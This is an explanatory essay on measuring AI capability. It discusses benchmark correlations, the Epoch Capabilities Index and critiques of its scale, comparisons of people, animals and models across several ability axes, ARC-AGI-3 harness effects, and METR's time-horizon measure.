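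AI systems have differed in how far their abilities extend beyond the task they were trained on. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text from the web, but they beat specialised programs at many language tasks they hadn't been trained for.

Correlations alone can't show whether the abilities that benchmarks test have anything in common beyond an outside influence. Suppose that ten abilities are unrelated except that a developer's spending accounts for 70 percent of the variance in each. Any two of them will then correlate at 0.7, about as strongly as the benchmarks do. Spending would be a shared influence, like poor nutrition or a good school in Shalizi's account of people, or hunger in a badly designed experiment on mice.

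Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that models carry out on their own, and its models became excellent at those but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if an improvement in one area spread to all the others. But they might buy such material even in the deep world, as the quickest way to improve the shared ability.

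Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and testing whether it correlates with the general component. A high correlation would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention than others, which could make unusual abilities look more separate than they are.

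A training experiment would test for a shared ability more directly. Developers could train several copies of one model, each on a different skill, and measure how much the other skills improve. This would resemble the breeding experiments on rats and flies. Tryon's maze-bright rats, for example, were good at little besides mazes. If a copy trained only on mathematics also became better at law and at planning a journey, that would be much better evidence of a shared ability than more correlations.

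If benchmark scores correlate because developers work on every capability at once, Epoch AI expects models to keep improving across the board only while developers can afford to do so.

### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence. They do so because Gignac and Szodorai distinguish intelligence, which requires novel tasks, from achievement on tasks that the test-taker has practised.

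A strong general factor doesn't show whether the benchmarks measure intelligence or achievement, because scores on achievement tests also correlate positively with one another. Many of Spearman's original correlations came from school examinations. Ilić and Gignac's battery also contained no good test of solving unfamiliar problems. Its three reasoning tests were two sets of mathematics questions and one set about which everyday event is likely to come next, all of which resemble material that models read in training.

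In 2011, after IBM's computer Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to have experts write a new battery of intelligence tests for a computer to take. At the first level of the challenge, programmers could add data and methods after seeing what the tests involved, much as Watson's makers had prepared it for the quiz. At the second, the computer would have to rely on what it already had. Detterman would count only success at the second level as intelligence. Language models come closer to this than Watson did, since one model can attempt almost any question in words, but practice on questions in a similar style may still raise its scores on new ones.

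In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping intelligence as a standard for AI models. They compared models' scores on ARC, Chollet's benchmark of visual puzzles, with people's preferences between the models' answers, and found that people didn't necessarily prefer the models with higher ARC scores. Scores on several practical tasks, such as picking out the names in a text, didn't follow ARC scores closely either. This suggests that ARC scores are a poor guide to choosing an assistant. It's weaker evidence about whether ARC measures intelligence, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or length.

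They propose measuring *generality* instead, defined as a model's expected performance over a whole range of tasks. This doesn't require a hidden trait, but someone has to decide how common each task is, so the problem of choosing weights returns. They also suggest a second measure, which is high when a model's successes lie close together on a scale of difficulty. It helps identify models that solve hard problems but fail at trivial ones. Used alone, though, it would rate a model that solves only the easiest tasks as more general than one that also solves many harder ones.

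### Lewis's argument about intervals

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Taken literally, the 24-point step from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 was bigger than the 20-point step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the data can't support such comparisons. Benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but the size of the gap comes from the curve Epoch AI chose.

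In the earlier example, going from 27 to 88 percent took 3 units. On the same logistic curve, going from 88 to 99 percent takes another 2.6 units. On a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, the second gain is less than a fifth as large as the first. Lewis points out that the index's own developers tried a line of this kind, and it fitted the benchmark data as well as the logistic curve did. Each accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in scores.

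The index also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, though it may be shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Lewis compares this to IQ, where test publishers fit people's ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

Lewis is more worried about the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year. Reasoning models appeared at about that time, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Lewis calculates that the new benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If they also test what the new models are best at, the index could have risen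 faster even if general progress had not sped up.

METR's measure may not be independent confirmation, because it too joins a set of short, simple tasks to a set of longer ones that probably distinguish between models more sharply. Lewis presents this only as a possibility, since real acceleration would produce the same data. Recalculating the trend using only benchmarks that existed before 2024 could test this, but the best models now get nearly full marks on many of those.

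Even a perfect scale of success at mathematics benchmark questions would measure only how well a system answers them, which is not the same as how good it is at mathematics. Lewis compares this to football, where running speed has a true ratio scale and helps a player, but nobody thinks that a player who runs 10 percent faster is 10 percent better at football.

Lewis concedes that replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable one would leave the broad picture much the same, though it would change fine detail such as the gap between two successive versions of a model. He also accepts that people can sometimes compare gaps without a proper scale. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, but that gap is smaller than the one between the United States and North Korea, even though democracy has no unit of measurement.

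The best reply to Lewis is that temperature scales also began with a choice. A commenter on the essay notes that there is no obvious reason to consider the step from 10 to 100 kelvins larger or smaller than the step from 100 to 1,000, and that scientists keep a model if it predicts things they care about. The index is arguably useful in this way. The best models' scores have risen roughly linearly for long periods, although the index's formula doesn't use dates, and equal steps on it correspond to roughly equal multiples of METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points.

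This reply justifies using the index to forecast time horizons, but it doesn't show that each point represents an equal amount of intelligence. Different thermometers gave closely matching readings, and physicists eventually explained why. AI measures differ even in the shape of progress they show, which is roughly a straight line on the index and a steep exponential curve in hours of work. Ho and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas many users had the opposite impression. They suggest that the mismatch may come from sparse data on the older models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second gap feel smaller. On Lewis's view, neither the index nor users' impressions can establish which gap was really larger.

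## Tests given to people, animals and machines alike

The Epoch Capabilities Index was designed to compare AI models with each other. To put a person or a crow on the same scale, researchers have to give people, crows and models the same tests, or at least tests whose difficulty they can express in a common unit. Several groups have tried, and they disagree about whether the result should be one number or many.

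### Why one index cannot hold both people and models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added people to the index by treating them as extra test-takers. It collected scores from different groups of people on the same benchmarks as the models and sorted them into nine tiers, including average people, skilled generalists working outside their own field, experts in the relevant field, committees and top performers. In September 2026 the lab published a study explaining why a single index could not cover them all.

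GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Skilled people from other fields scored 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored 95 percent. In VPCT, test-takers see a picture of a ball and predict which of three buckets it will fall into. Three volunteers answered almost every question correctly, but many models that do well on science questions do badly on visual puzzles like these.

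In Epoch AI's formula, a test-taker with more capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If the volunteers beat a model at predicting the ball but the model beats them at science, the volunteers' capability would have to be both higher and lower than the model's. No choice of difficulties or slopes can fit both results, so the lab had to leave eight benchmarks that people find easy out of its one-number index.

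The lab then gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one, using this formula:

score = *f* + (1 − *f*) × σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, each *a* is the weight of one ability on a benchmark, and *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. The floor *f* is the score expected from guessing, such as 25 percent when each question has four options.

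Suppose there are only two abilities, puzzles and science, and nobody can score by guessing. A person has an ability of 3 in puzzles and 0 in science, and a model has the reverse. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 that tests only puzzles, the person scores σ(2), or 88 percent, and the model scores σ(−1), or 27 percent. On a matching science benchmark, the scores are reversed.

Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That is doubtful for some tasks, since knowing chemistry won't help someone who can't use the required software. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two versions made worse predictions.

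### Where people and models stood on the four axes

The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depended almost only on it. Most of the lab's runs gave these positions for the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, around the level of skilled generalists, below experts |
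| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA and other older tests | Below people, but nobody had tested the newest models |

The models' lead in science is partly due to what the tests measure. On WMDP's chemistry questions, which cover knowledge relevant to weapons, people with doctorates in the field scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. Models have read about all of chemistry, while a chemist knows only one part of it well. Every model since 2023 has scored above the human tiers on this axis, including models that nobody would have trusted to do research. The lab itself thinks the axis measures breadth of recall more than skill at science.

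Four axes predicted the data much better than one. The lab estimated how much probability each version would give to scores it had not seen, and compared the results on a logarithmic scale where each point multiplies the combined probability by about 2.7. Four axes beat one by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33. Three axes trailed four by only 191 points, so most of the gain came from adding the second and third axes. Some of the gain was inevitable because this comparison included the benchmarks that people find easy.

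### How far to trust the axes

The lab had scores for only 6 percent of the possible test-taker and benchmark pairs. The average test-taker had about six scores, and the calculation had to estimate four abilities from them. Without further assumptions, separate runs found different sets of axes. The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the one before.

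These assumptions are reasonable, but they partly determine the result. None of the lab's experts had taken the three puzzle benchmarks that define fluid intelligence. Their lead over the models on that axis comes largely from assuming that an expert in chemistry, say, is at least as good at puzzles as a generalist.

Even with the assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those four, the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence but were about to pass every human tier on agentic tasks. These four runs fit the scores as well as the other six did.

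Each tier also combines scores from different people, whereas a single model takes every test, so no actual person has the tier's profile. The "skilled generalist" tier consists of science and engineering graduates on ARC-AGI, and of people with or studying for doctorates on GPQA. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it is one computer science student who did not especially like mathematics.

The method also assumes measurement invariance, because it gives each benchmark the same four weights for people and models. Since there are only nine human tiers, the axes come mostly from differences between AI models. When Herrmann's team gave children and chimpanzees the same tasks, the tasks grouped differently in the two species, and the same could happen with people and models. A person might solve ARC puzzles by seeing shapes while a model solves them by writing rules. If so, the "fluid intelligence"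 axis would rank both by their success at puzzles without measuring the same ability in each.

The study is therefore much better evidence against a single index than for these four axes. The reversal between visual puzzles and science questions appears in the raw scores and doesn't depend on any of the assumptions.

### Tasks borrowed from animal research

None of those benchmarks could be used to test an animal. The Animal-AI environment, which Matthew Crosby and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead adapts classic animal experiments for computer programs. The program controls a simple body in a simulated arena and has to reach food. In one kind of task, the food sits behind a transparent barrier, as in the cylinder task. In another, the food rolls out of sight, and the program has to act as though the food still exists. In a third, two of three hiding places are visibly empty, so the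 food must be in the remaining one.

In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave some of these tasks to 52 children aged six to ten and compared their results with those of 30 AI systems from a 2019 competition. The children and the AI systems did about equally well at simply steering towards food, but the children were significantly better at getting round barriers, working out a location by elimination and remembering hidden objects. Both groups did badly on tasks that involved tools.

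This design removes one of Macphail's contextual variables, since the children and programs control the same body and see the same screen. But it doesn't equalise experience, because the children had spent years handling real objects, while most of the programs had learned only in the arena. The gap in scores would therefore be an unfair comparison of intelligence under Chollet's definition, which takes prior knowledge and practice into account, although it's a fair comparison of what each could do.

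In a 2024 study, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models on some of the same tasks by giving them images of the arena and having them reply with simple movement commands. The models completed some tasks without special training, but children did better. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the result doesn't show how well current models would do.

No animals took part in these comparisons. Crows and apes did the original experiments with real food and barriers, and a simulated version may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to thinking. Animal-AI can test whether a program solves the kind of problem that researchers set for crows, but it can't score a crow and a program on the same scale.

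### A percentage of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, proposes a more direct use of human tests. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores ten areas of ability, based mainly on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, out of 10 points each, and reports results for two OpenAI models.

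| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores are well behind those of current models. The profile still shows that a system with full marks in mathematics could not store what it learned from one day to the next, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

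The total depends on how the ten scores are combined, which is a choice rather than a discovery about intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten areas equally to emphasise breadth, but warn that a system could score 90 percent and still be crippled by having no long-term memory. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 zero.

People's test scores correlate, so a good score in mathematics is some evidence of a good memory. This inference fails for GPT-5, which developed differently and scored 10 in mathematics but 0 in memory. Inferring IQ from vocabulary can fail in a similar way for people with Williams syndrome. The areas are sensible things to test in a machine, but the theory's evidence for combining them comes from people.

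### Describing the tasks instead of the test-takers

ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, starts by rating the demands of each question on 18 scales, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale has a written scoring guide. A question about an obscure tax rule might score high on specialist knowledge and low on logic. One scale covers how unusual a question is, which helps to distinguish solving a problem from remembering the answer.

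A model's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. The ADeLe Team argue that this measure is more stable than factors extracted from a population of models. Factor analysis can't find an ability that every current model has, or one that every model lacks, because such an ability causes no differences between them. A scale based on the demands of the questions keeps its meaning when the population changes, as a comparison between people, animals and machines would require.

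The team also used the method to check construct validity, by comparing what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what their questions required. SciBench, a set of science problems, scored highest at 40 percent, and nine of the 14 scored zero. A benchmark meant to isolate reasoning, for instance, may also require specialist knowledge, so a low score could reflect a lack of either.

Demand profiles also predict success on individual questions. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, a predictor based on ADeLe gives the first a higher chance of success about 88 percent of the time, or about 85 percent for kinds of task the predictor has not seen before. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. For the other 14 models, the figure on unseen kinds of task ranged from 73 to 84 percent.

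This is good evidence that the profile contains real information about the models, but it's not yet evidence about other minds, because the first version covers only language models and uses only text questions. The team think the approach can extend to systems with vision and bodies. The profile also keeps the 18 levels separate, so anyone comparing the overall intelligence of two models still has to choose how to weight them.

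### Puzzles designed to be new to everyone

Chollet designed his ARC benchmarks to need only knowledge that all people share, so that a test-taker couldn't succeed by having read more. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees coloured grids change according to an unstated rule and must produce the next grid. The average test-taker solved 60 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, while a panel of people together could solve practically all of them. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent and that three other teams passed 85 percent.

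ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is before planning how to reach it, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the change as a move from passive problem-solving to adapting on the fly.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes down between moves, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a larger effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved all six levels of one game once it could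 keep its reasoning, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

Macphail would have called the harness a contextual variable, like the size of the cylinder in the experiments on cats. There is a good case for the more generous harness, which keeps a model's reasoning from one move to the next. People remember why they made their last move, so deleting a model's reasoning after every move puts it at a disadvantage they don't have. But the generous harness relies on the developer's own software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* points out that rival developers can't use it, so the harness is a poor basis for comparing models from different companies.

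Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. Counting actions comes closer to Chollet's definition than counting solved puzzles, because it measures how little practice a player needs. But it covers only practice inside the game, not the enormous amount of text and code Astra learned from beforehand. It also leaves out money, and the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000. Whether Astra learns more efficiently than people depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions, data or money.

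In the four-axis study, whose data ended just before Astra's release, experts still led in fluid intelligence, and the trend suggested that models would catch up in spring 2027. ARC-AGI-3 tests related skills, and the best model is already ahead of the typical tester there. ARC Prize cautions that mastering the benchmark doesn't prove general intelligence, because its games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

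### Human working time as a common unit

METR avoids an arbitrary scale by measuring tasks in hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task. They then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The model's time horizon *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent:

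chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.69, a model should succeed at 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. If METR required 80 percent success instead of 50, the same model's horizon would be only one hour, so the choice of success rate can change how capable a model looks by a factor of four.

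In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and they estimate that it now doubles every 3.6 months.

Hours have a true zero, so a horizon looks like a measurement on a ratio scale. But the hours measure how long a task takes a person, not how difficult it is for a machine. Copying figures from a thousand forms might take someone two days and a program a few seconds. Recognising a friend takes a person less than a second, yet computers couldn't do it for decades.

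Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the relationship using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is an example of the problem Lewis raised about intervals.

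A model's horizon may also lengthen because it makes fewer mistakes, rather than because it can solve harder problems. Suppose a task is a chain of ten-minute steps, a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The model will complete a chain of 69 steps, or about 11 and a half hours of work, in half of its attempts. If its error rate per step falls from 1 percent to half a percent, its horizon doubles to about 23 hours, even though it still can't do any step that was beyond it before.

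The human times are uncertain too. The journalist Lee noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) that one model's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally doesn't change their growth rate.

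Changing the tasks has a bigger effect on the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend therefore shows very fast growth, but the exact rate is uncertain.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's figures also depend on the kind of task. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the original tasks were too artificial to show much about real work. A program could score all of them, none required working with other agents, and few carried a severe penalty for mistakes. He also objects that a small, unrepresentative group of people set the human times.

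OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal data that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. On a METR-style curve, that implies a time horizon of a little over two hours. Naam concludes from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that charts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do.

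The charts are less wrong than Naam's title suggests. OpenAI estimated the human times instead of measuring them, and its tasks often depend on knowledge of its own systems, which would slow down a new employee too. But the two horizons, both expressed in human hours, differ roughly tenfold, which shows that a model has no single horizon. The success rate also varied with the type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring a model's training and 25 percent for writing the code that runs a model for users.

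METR's November update included some tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming.

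### If models come to lead on every axis

Test-taker A beat B on both word puzzles and mazes, so no choice of weights could put B first. Likewise, if a model led people on all four of the lab's axes, the choice of weights would not affect which ranked higher.

This would give only an order, not an amount. It also wouldn't help rank two leading models against each other, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each led on a different index. And a lead on an axis is an average, so people may still do better on some tasks within that axis.

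A complete lead also holds only for the axes included. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in every computable environment, and the four axes leave out abilities such as moving a body through a cluttered room, or learning a job over several months and remembering it. Adding either could make the ranking depend on the weights again.

Of the abilities researchers have tested recently, judgment seems to be the hardest for AI models. The evidence for a lasting gap is thin, because METR used few tasks that test judgment and relied on its own staff's opinion of what was useful. Fluid intelligence looked like the hardest in August 2026, but within days a new model had mastered the latest games designed to test it.

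None of these four axes is suited to measuring other species. A crow's score of zero on all four would mean little. A model that outscored people on every axis would also outscore crows, but its scores wouldn't measure how well it could find hidden food.
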